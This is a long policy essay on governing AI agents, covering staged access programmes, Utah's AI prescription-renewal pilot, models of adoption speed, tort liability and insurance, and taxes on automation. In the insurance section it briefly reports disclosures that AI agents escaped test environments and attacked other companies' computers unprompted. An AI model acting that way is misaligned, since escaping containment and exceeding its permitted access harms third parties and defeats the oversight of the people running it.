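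By October, Anthropic's access system looked more like a set of licences. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access is for ordinary security teams and individual researchers. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users to test critical systems such as power grids. The upper tiers require more proof, including background checks on staff, and the US government helps review applications for the highest. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose this access until it is back within the limit. This is a small example of an automatic return, though Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

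### Medical agents as trainee doctors

In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed that AI systems which treat patients on their own should qualify much as doctors do. Bergman explained the idea to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to at least match the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for a defined scope in that setting, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe. The licence would need renewal every year or two. A new federal office, funded by fees from developers, would run the scheme.

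The exam is the weaker half of this plan. Examiners don't test whether a person knows to worry when a patient stops making sense, because anyone who passes a medical exam almost certainly does, but nobody can assume the same of a model. Supervised practice comes closer to testing this kind of knowledge, and Bergman also wants every health system to measure results on its own patients. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital prediction tool, is a warning example because its vendor's reports of good performance did not guarantee good performance elsewhere.

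Utah announced a pilot in January 2026, without a federal scheme in place, in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the agent can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, that physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, and that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the developer. TechTarget reports that each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The agent may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

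Some of the evidence that Doctronic gave the state was about urgent care rather than prescription renewals. According to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, the company had compared its system with clinicians on 500 urgent care cases and said the treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time. Planning treatment for urgent care has little to do with deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another 90 days.

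The first five months of the pilot gave a lower figure. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That means physicians disagreed with a recommended renewal in six or seven of every 100 requests. Doctors also disagree with one another, so this doesn't measure injuries, but it is a good reason to keep physician review for now. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

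In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had started the pilot without consulting it, and recommended immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed the board's letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state kept the pilot going and pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. In May the state was still examining whether the agent should need access to a patient's existing health record, the subject of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). That seems late to settle a basic entry condition. By October the programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

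### Two models of how fast to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a technology whose harms are not yet known slowly at first, then faster as years pass without a disaster. Gans finds that fast adoption can be better because it reveals the harms sooner.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a probability μ that the new technology will cause a disaster, which would then arrive at a rate of λ a year. A sector that is using the technology at that moment will be unable to switch back with probability η. It should adopt only if

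gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

The loss from being stuck is

Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)

Here Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Each unit of Q_N produces α of output and, after a disaster, δ of damage. The first term is the old technology's lost output, and the second is the new technology's damage minus the output it still produces.

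Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, and the average wait for a disaster, if one is coming, is 20 years. After 20 years without one, μ falls to about 8%. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

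A better technology should spread more slowly, though this seems odd, because the damage grows with the technology's power. As its growth rate g_N approaches the discount rate ρ, the loss from being stuck with the technology becomes enormous. Waiting gives up comparatively little, because most of the benefit lies far in the future.

Firms that ignore part of the damage they do to others will adopt AI too early. One remedy is a regulatory sandbox, a form of staged deployment by industry in which low-damage sectors adopt freely and the rest wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind improves on no regulation.

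Their model assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to show itself. Suppose an agent brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if everyone uses it. There is a 27% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. (These numbers are not Gans's own, but they fit the model.) Without learning, nobody should use the agent, because 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.08. If full use reveals any harm and society can then stop, adopting at once is worth

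−0.08 + 0.9 × 0.73 × 1 = 0.58

and is clearly the right choice. If society cannot stop, full adoption is worth 1.9 × (−0.08) = −0.15, a loss. The best plan is then to adopt about 45% in the first period and expand only if no harm appears, which is worth about 0.07.

The results of both models therefore depend heavily on irreversibility. If η is zero in Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, the right-hand side disappears, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology is more productive. Gans's argument for speed is also strongest when adoption is reversible. Small first steps make most sense when people learn about harm through use and cannot easily undo what they have adopted. Refusals of food claims are relatively easy to reverse, so a regulator could make stage 1 fairly wide. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so no later stage can correct the first.

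### Rare disasters, chosen trials and the way back

If n cases pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect record on Utah's first 250 patients would be compatible with a serious error in one patient in 83. The risk of the $50 million fraud is even harder to detect. If the fraud has a 1% chance of happening each year, a six-month first stage would pass without it 99.5% of the time. In practice the figure would be higher, because criminals will wait for stage 3 rather than design an elaborate fraud against an agent that pays $500 at a time. A spending cap limits the loss in the meantime, but the cap has to rise for the agent to be useful, and the evidence for raising it comes from a period when there was little to steal.

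Sellers have also had much control over the early stages. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners and decided itself when its safeguards were ready, and Doctronic's physicians produced the first results in Utah. A company can get a good record without lying if it picks easy customers. Eric Bressman, also interviewed by Penn LDI, urged states that license medical AI to set clear standards instead of letting developers set the terms. An authority could choose the first customers at random and hire its own reviewers, although this is easier with insurance claims than with a model that can hack into banks.

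Deployments rarely return to an earlier stage. Fable 5 was withdrawn after three days on sale, but the stated reason was not a poor record at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on June 12 the White House issued a directive to ban foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic paused access for everyone. The loss of Fable 5 was already frustrating customers. Anthropic later restored both models.

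Returning to an earlier stage would be much harder for the insurer. By stage 3 it would probably have let most of its claims staff go, so a demotion would leave it with thousands of claims and too few people to handle them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, η rises with every stage. An authority that knew this would look for reasons not to apply its own rule. To keep the threat of demotion credible, the insurer would have to keep paying for spare staff or a contract with an outside claims firm, which could use up much of the saving from using the agent.

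## The case for liability first: deploy freely and pay for the harm

A liability-first regime doesn't need an official to move an agent forward or back a stage. Its supporters expect the home insurer to be careful anyway, because it will have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

### Letting the firm choose its precautions

The firms that build and run an agent usually know more about it than a regulator does. Licensing would make them hand that knowledge to officials, while liability gives them a reason to use it themselves. If a second model that checks the first would prevent $200,000 of harm, an insurer that pays for the harm will buy the checker for $50,000 without being told to. If the price is $300,000, the insurer will sensibly spend the money elsewhere. No official could make that calculation for thousands of different firms.

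Daniel Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that officials couldn't certify a model's safety. A drug's chemistry is fixed, but a language model's behaviour varies across an almost endless range of inputs, and even its developers can't predict all its failures. Lawsuits would instead show, case by case, which designs and uses cause injury, and industry standards could develop from the results. Lyons also points out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model without a government mandate, though nobody can tell how much of that caution came from fear of lawsuits, which weakens the example. Letting standards develop this way also means that injuries must happen first, which is tolerable when insurance can cover the harm but not when the harm is a pandemic.

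Gabriel Weil, a law professor, supports liability because he worries that developers take too many risks. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He was responding to three writers who thought tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

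### Negligence and strict liability

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes the two basic liability rules. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took less than due care, the level of care that courts require. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities such as blasting.

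Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm an accident would do. Society is best off when the firm chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h

A strictly liable firm bears both costs, so choosing that x is in its own interest. A firm under the negligence rule also chooses it if the court sets due care at that level, because spending less would expose the firm to paying h and spending more would gain it nothing.

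Under strict liability, a court needs to establish only the harm and its cause, while a negligence case also requires it to work out how much care was worth taking. That favours strict liability for AI agents, because there are few settled practices against which to judge a developer.

A negligence rule also encourages firms to do too much of a risky activity. Suppose a careful insurer's agent still does $500,000 of harm a year that no sensible precaution would prevent. Under negligence the insurer owes nothing, so it has no financial reason to consider whether an agent should handle claims.

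Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, and so impose strict liability. An agent that pays insurance claims for spoiled food isn't dangerous in that way, but its customers don't need it to be. Their policy is a contract, so the insurer owes them any valid claim, however careful it was.

### Shavell's four conditions

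In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability suits the claims agent well on knowledge and ability to pay, because its owner knows how it works and can easily refund $900. A frontier developer also knows its model better than officials do, but officials may know more about the criminals and foreign governments that would misuse it. No developer could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic.

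Escape from lawsuits is the real difficulty with the claims agent. It wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, at an average of $900 each. If only 50 of those customers notice and recover their money, the insurer keeps $855,000 that it owed to the other 950. Its mistakes are profitable! Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by q, the probability that the firm has to pay:

damages = h / q

If q is 5%, each successful customer would get $18,000, for a total of $900,000, which is just enough to remove the profit from refusing valid claims. An ordinary award of $900 plus interest is far too small to do this.

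Liability costs nothing to administer when agents do no harm, but lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the parties and the courts spend a dollar or more on the legal process, so a customer who loses $900 will struggle to find a lawyer.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both generally works best. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and under liability alone firms take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

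### When the firm cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $4 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution saves society, on average,

(1% − 0.5%) × $1 billion = $5 million

and is worth buying. But a firm with $100 million in assets can lose only $100 million, so under strict liability the same precaution saves it

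(1% − 0.5%) × $100 million = $0.5 million

and it will keep its $4 million.

The firm may also deploy an agent that it shouldn't. Its expected bill without the precaution is $1 million a year, so it will deploy the agent if it earns $3 million, even though society bears an expected loss of $10 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage because it can lose only its $100 million in assets.

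A negligence rule reduces the problem because a firm that takes due care is not liable, so the precaution saves it all of its expected liability rather than half. The table assumes that courts would require the precaution and that firms care only about average costs.

| Firm's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does the firm spend the $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
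| $100 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| $600 million | $3 million | $6 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Yes |

Strict liability requires less of the courts than negligence does. But if courts can identify the right precaution, firms with between $400 million and $800 million in assets take less care under strict liability than they would under negligence.

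The largest AI developers have far more than $800 million. Many firms that build agents on their models do not, so one remedy is to make the developers share liability with these smaller firms. Shavell thinks sharing liability this way reduces risk when the richer party has some control over the poorer one. A developer can refuse service to a careless customer, but it may never see which bank accounts the customer's agent can access.

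### Compulsory insurance

The law could also require the firm with $100 million to carry $1 billion of liability insurance. A fair premium would be $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it. The firm would then spend $4 million on the precaution to save $5 million in premiums, and it would deploy the agent only if the agent earned enough to cover the harm.

This works only if the liability insurer can tell whether the firm took the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the firm has no reason to take it. Compulsory cover can then lead firms to take fewer precautions. If the precaution cost only $300,000, an uninsured firm with $100 million would buy it to protect its own assets, but a fully insured one would not.

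As part of a package outlined in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, with coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. If no insurer would sell the required policy, the developer couldn't deploy. Insurers would in effect become the licensing authority, but unlike an ordinary one, they would lose money on a bad approval.

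### Punitive damages for disasters that nobody could pay for

No insurance policy would cover the worst disasters, and no court could make a developer pay for them afterward. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore wants courts to act before one happens. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the accident and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make the amount developers expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

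Here is a simplified version. A model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 5% chance each year of a related $10 million accident. To make the developer bear the catastrophic risk, the punitive award after such an accident would have to be

$100 million / 5% = $2 billion

That is 200 times the actual damage. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a case about an insurer's handling of a claim, the Supreme Court held that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the true chance were one in 10,000, the award should be $20 billion. So liability requires the same hard estimate as licensing, though the court making it at least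 has a real accident to study.

Developers might also prevent the accidents that trigger awards without reducing the larger danger. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that awards should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. An accident would bring a large award if preventing it would have required the developer to fix the deeper fault, and a small one if a simple filter would have prevented it.

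The proposal fails if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with such cases, and with cases where a leading laboratory's progress pushes its rivals to be less careful. The argument for licensing is strongest when there are no earlier accidents, because nobody then has any harm to sue over before the catastrophe.

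### Prices based on an agent's record

Unlike the drivers and factory managers whom insurers usually cover, AI agents can leave a log of every file they open and every payment they make. An underwriter, who decides what cover to sell and at what price, could use these logs to see how often an agent breaks a rule and how much money it could access when it does.

Suppose one firm's agent causes $20,000 of losses a year on average and another's causes $180,000. If both firms pay a flat premium of $100,000, the careful one pays $80,000 towards the other's mistakes, and neither saves anything by improving. If insurers based premiums on logs, each firm would pay for its own risk. The logs would also largely meet Shavell's condition that insurers must be able to observe care.

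Like any short record, logs provide little evidence about rare losses such as the $50 million fraud. The price should also change whenever the firm replaces the underlying model.

A San Francisco start-up, Harbor, has raised $10 million to try something similar. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The approach is promising, but a single $50 million fraud would be five times what Harbor raised, so a company relying on it should check who else would pay claims under the policy.

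### What insurers cover now

Many insurance policies still don't mention AI, which insurers call "silent AI". For years, ordinary policies covered AI losses because nothing excluded them. That began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" such systems, as Alan Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. The form defines generative AI broadly enough to include most agents built on language models.

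In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers as silent on AI and the market as split. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most business customers had not checked their cover. Professional policies matter more for the claims agent, because a wrongful refusal is neither an injury nor property damage.

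Insurers worry most about receiving many claims at once. In Alan Lyons's example, a badly calibrated vision system passes a whole production run of faulty goods, so one error can lead to thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little history from which to price such losses. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Saini also reports doubt about whether policies cover losses from agents that act on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' computers without being instructed to.

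A firm whose insurance excludes harm from AI is still liable for that harm. A rich firm without cover therefore still has good reason to be careful, perhaps more than it had with cover whose terms didn't depend on its precautions. The victims of a poor firm are worse off, because they lose the insurance that might have paid them. Exclusions of hacking losses some 20 years ago led to a large market in separate cyber insurance, and AI cover may develop in the same way. Until it does, a law that made insurance compulsory would keep many agents out of use.

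### Whether liability changes accident rates

The economic case for liability assumes that firms take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause. Three studies of older industries found that liability changes behaviour, but not always in the direction its supporters would expect.

Price Fishback studied coal mining in 23 American states from 1903 to 1930, as Fishback and Kantor (2000) recount in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*. Before states reformed their liability laws, an injured miner usually had to prove the employer's negligence and overcome several legal defences. Some states then weakened those defences, and most later adopted workers' compensation, under which employers paid fixed benefits regardless of fault. Fishback compared death rates across states and years, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, machinery, strikes and days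 worked. The laws that weakened employers' defences were associated with a 20% higher death rate, and workers' compensation with a 28% higher one.

Mine owners did respond, with first-aid teams and safety training. But miners earned money by the ton, and many deaths came from roof falls in remote parts of the mine, where miners had skipped putting in props so they could load coal faster. Supervisors couldn't watch every room, and better compensation meant a miner's family would lose less money if he died. Better reporting of deaths may explain part of the rise.

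Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, found the opposite result for workers' compensation in a later period. They combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on deaths at work to examine how death rates varied with the benefits available. Their estimates imply that death rates would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. They conclude that higher premiums gave employers a reason to improve safety, and that this outweighed any carelessness among workers. However, they could not directly observe death rates in the absence of workers' compensation.

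Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied a 1994 US law that stopped people from suing the makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared older planes with younger ones before and after the law, allowing for age, model and year. The probability of an accident fell by about 11% once owners could no longer sue. Planes that turned 18 in later years showed almost the same drop. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the drop disappeared, as expected if the law was the cause. In a post about the published version, Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok put the fall at about 13.6%.

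The pilots had become more careful. They made fewer night flights, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. The manufacturers could do almost nothing about planes they had sold 18 years earlier, so the study isolates the behavior of owners and pilots. For the same reason, it can't show whether the threat of lawsuits had made manufacturers design safer planes.

Fishback's result conflicts most directly with Viscusi and Moore's, since both concern workers' compensation. The difference may be partly due to who could prevent the accidents. Fishback and Kantor cite other studies in which the same early reforms reduced deaths from machinery and on the railways, where employers could fit guards or supervise workers cheaply, although a reanalysis of the machinery data could not rule out zero effect from workers' compensation. Insurance may also explain part of the difference. In the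 early twentieth century, insurers priced risk more accurately by industry than by individual firm, so a mine owner who improved safety may have saved little on premiums.

For AI agents, this suggests dividing liability according to control. A customer can do almost nothing to stop the claims agent from refusing a valid claim, so full compensation is unlikely to make customers careless. But a company that hires an agent controls what the agent may spend and which accounts it may use. If the developer paid for every loss, that company would have less reason to set tight limits, just as pilots had less reason to be careful before 1994.

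Heavy liability can also keep safer products off the market. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability costs for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. A hospital might likewise keep an outdated AI model if lawsuits made the better one too expensive. These studies all concern accidents common enough to measure, so they are of little use for judging a disaster that would bankrupt the firm responsible.

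### American and European law in December 2026

A company can already be liable under ordinary law for what its AI agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

In the United States, the SAFE AI draft has a clause on unintended actions against third parties. It would help most when an agent attacks a stranger's computer, since the victim has no contract with anyone involved. It would help less when a criminal deliberately uses a model for an attack, because the attack is arguably intended. The draft combines the clause with government testing, which is close to the combination that works best in Shavell's model.

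The European Union has gone further for physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that firms place on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer is liable without proof of negligence if a defect kills or injures someone, damages property or destroys data, although the directive excludes property and data used only for work. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that its updates introduce after the sale. Courts can order it to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But the manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers will probably rely on that defence when a model does something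 nobody foresaw.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims for harm that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts presume a link between a firm's breach of duty and what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an agent refuses a European family's valid insurance claim, the family must therefore still rely on its insurance contract and national law.

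## The case for economic readiness: taxes, pacing and the protection of jobs

A claims handler who loses a job to an AI agent has nobody to sue, because doing someone's work more cheaply is not a legal wrong. Licensing would not help the handler either if the agent passed the licensing tests. Economic readiness is the only condition for deployment that could account for this loss, but its supporters disagree about who should judge it. The commercial version leaves the judgment to the firms that buy agents, while the social version gives the public a say in how fast agents replace people, even when the agents work well.

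### The market as a filter

A home insurer won't keep an AI agent that pays fraudsters, drives customers away or costs more than the staff it replaces. It can test the agent on years of past claims, and it loses its own money if it chooses badly. On the commercial view, a public permit would only be a slower version of a check that firms already make.

The history of early AI products gives this view some support. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that these products first spread in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can check the result in seconds. So buyers started with roughly the uses that a cautious regulator might have picked.

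This may not last, because computing power keeps making agents cheaper while checking their work still takes human time. Suppose the claims agent decides a house fire claim for $5, and checking the decision takes $300 of an expert's time. An insurer that checks every claim saves little, while a rival that checks none can charge lower premiums. Catalini and colleagues conclude that deploying unverified agents becomes "privately rational", because the firm keeps the saving while others bear much of the risk. The market is good at catching faults that cost the agent's buyer money, but it is less likely to catch wrongful refusals, which save the insurer money.

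The commercial version also has a problem on its own terms. In insurance, people learn to judge difficult claims by handling easy ones for years. An insurer that gives the easy claims to an AI agent can still hire experienced staff from its competitors, but if every insurer hands over its easy claims, nobody trains the next generation. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Their argument is theoretical and they don't measure how fast expertise is disappearing, but if they are right, firms will gradually lose the people who can tell whether an AI agent is reliable.

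### Why lost wages alone do not justify a tax

The social version of the argument is that even a perfectly reliable agent can do harm if it is deployed too quickly. If an insurer replaces its claims handlers over ten years, many will retire or change jobs in the ordinary way, but if every insurer in a city dismisses its handlers in the same spring, they will all apply for the same few vacancies.

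The cost of automation is smaller than the wages displaced workers lose, because their employers save those wages and the workers can find other jobs. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims handler who earns $60,000 a year with an agent that costs $20,000 a year to run, and the handler finds another job that pays $45,000. The insurer gains $40,000 a year and the handler loses $15,000, so together they gain $25,000, which is the value of the handler's new work minus the cost of the agent. The insurer could make up the handler's whole loss and still be $25,000 a year better off.

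Usually it doesn't, which may be unfair, but the automation is still efficient in the economist's sense because the gains are larger than the losses. Someone who wants to tax automation on efficiency grounds has to show that firms automate too much or too early, which requires some market to be working badly.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find such a failure in the credit market. In their model, automation lowers pay in one occupation. Workers there can move to another only when an opportunity comes up. They may spend time unemployed or retraining, and some of their skills are useless in the new job. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. They want to borrow against the recovery, but lenders won't lend them enough.

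The firm goes wrong by weighing present costs against future profits at the market interest rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that automating sooner costs a handler $10,000 this year but adds $11,500 to their pay in four years, because a more productive economy raises wages in the work they move to. At 3% interest, the later sum is worth about $10,200 today, slightly more than the loss. But a handler who can't borrow and is behind on the rent would much rather have the $10,000 now, and the firm has no reason to take this into account.

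A tax that delays automation shifts some of the handler's income to the earlier years, when they need it most. Beraja and Zorzi find such a tax worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about equality. Their model, fitted to the American economy, gives a tax that starts at roughly 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to about zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16.

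The gains from the tax are modest. Workers in the automated occupation gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%. Giving the average displaced worker about $20,000 in wage supplements would help them as much as the tax does, and if Congress funded this, most of the reason for the tax would disappear. But supplements for the whole workforce would cost far more than the United States budgets for its existing programme for workers displaced by trade.

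The model is also based on occupational wages since 1980, a period in which machines took decades to take over routine work. Agents could replace claims handlers in three or four years. Fewer of them would have time to move to other jobs, so the case for slowing down would probably be stronger, but the 7% is not an estimate for AI agents.

### Governments that cannot pay the losers directly

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) starts from the fact that a government can't identify everyone who loses from automation and pay them. If it could, it would have no need to tax robots. A tax office sees what people earn, but it can't easily tell whether someone earning $30,000 is a routine worker with a full-time job or a specialist who works ten hours a week. If the government gives generous support to everyone earning $30,000, some specialists will cut their hours to get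 it.

A robot tax helps low earners indirectly. Robots replace routine workers and make specialists more productive, so taxing robots narrows the pay gap between the two groups. Specialists then have less to gain by passing themselves off as low earners, and the government can afford to be more generous to genuine low earners. The drawback is that the economy produces a little less than it could.

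Guerreiro and colleagues put the best robot tax at 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. By then, the workers who chose routine jobs before robots became cheap will have retired, and younger people could have chosen other skills. But a government would have to keep its promise to end the tax. Each new cohort of routine workers would give it a reason to extend the tax, and young people who expect an extension have less reason to learn other skills.

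Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how robots are used in production. Their tax formula depends on how robots change wages at different income levels, which economists can estimate from data. They used a study of American industrial robots from 1990 to 2007, in which one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. Their April 2022 draft gave a tax of 3.78% to 6.42%, but Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that the published range was 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning says people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

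Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax on robots may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. The thousandth robot in an industry may change wages much less than the tenth did, so taxing it does less for the lowest earners. This complicates proposals to raise the tax as more jobs disappear.

All three models support a small tax, and in the two that follow it over time, the tax eventually ends. None supports a ban. Their results also contradict Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax is needed to replace the income tax displaced workers no longer pay. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. That result depends on robot makers competing away their profits and on much of the benefit going to specialists, who pay income tax on it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that about three-quarters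 of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. If agents shift income from wages to the owners of AI companies, whom current law taxes more lightly, the economy could grow while revenue shrinks.

### A tax on a dismissal

A tax meant to correct the timing of automation should equal the part of the transition cost that the firm ignores. Suppose each dismissal of a claims handler costs $30,000 in months without work, retraining and lost skills, and the insurer pays $18,000 in severance. The tax should then be

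$30,000 − $18,000 = $12,000

The insurer has 100 handlers. Twenty will leave in a year anyway, and the other 80 plan to stay for at least two more years. Using the agent instead of a handler saves $25,000 a year.

Without the tax, the insurer dismisses all 100, since even one year's saving is more than the severance. With the tax, each dismissal costs it $30,000. It keeps the 20 who are about to leave, because replacing them one year early would save only $25,000. It still dismisses the other 80, each of whom would have cost it at least $50,000 more than the agent. The tax raises $960,000, exactly enough to cover what severance didn't if the government gives the money to the 80 people.

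An insurer that raised its severance to $30,000 would owe no tax. An insurer could also avoid the tax by never hiring anyone, and whether that matters depends on how jobs are disappearing.

### What waiting would cost

Opponents of slowing automation can point to the growth that society would give up. In the RAND comparison, Sytsma estimates that an economy with autonomous agents would be about 3.6 times as large by 2045 as one limited to assistive tools. In this model, growth comes from new ideas. Tools make researchers more productive, but population growth still limits their number, whereas firms that use agents can turn computing power into more researchers.

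Giving up agents until 2045 would make sense only if the gains in safety, stability or fairness were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. An economy with only assistive AI grew faster than one with agents in about 2% of the simulations, where agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

These numbers are a good argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against a 5% tax that fades after 25 years. The largest advantages appeared in simulations where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce. A government could slow the replacement of claims handlers and dockworkers while leaving research agents alone, and would probably keep much of the growth. The estimate also assumes that agents are safe and that the transition is cheap, which are the two points in dispute.

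### Token taxes and other proposals of 2026

Several governments have already used the tax system to discourage automation. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for automation and that Nevada put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles. In Geneva, the cantonal parliament proposed a tax on automated cashiers.

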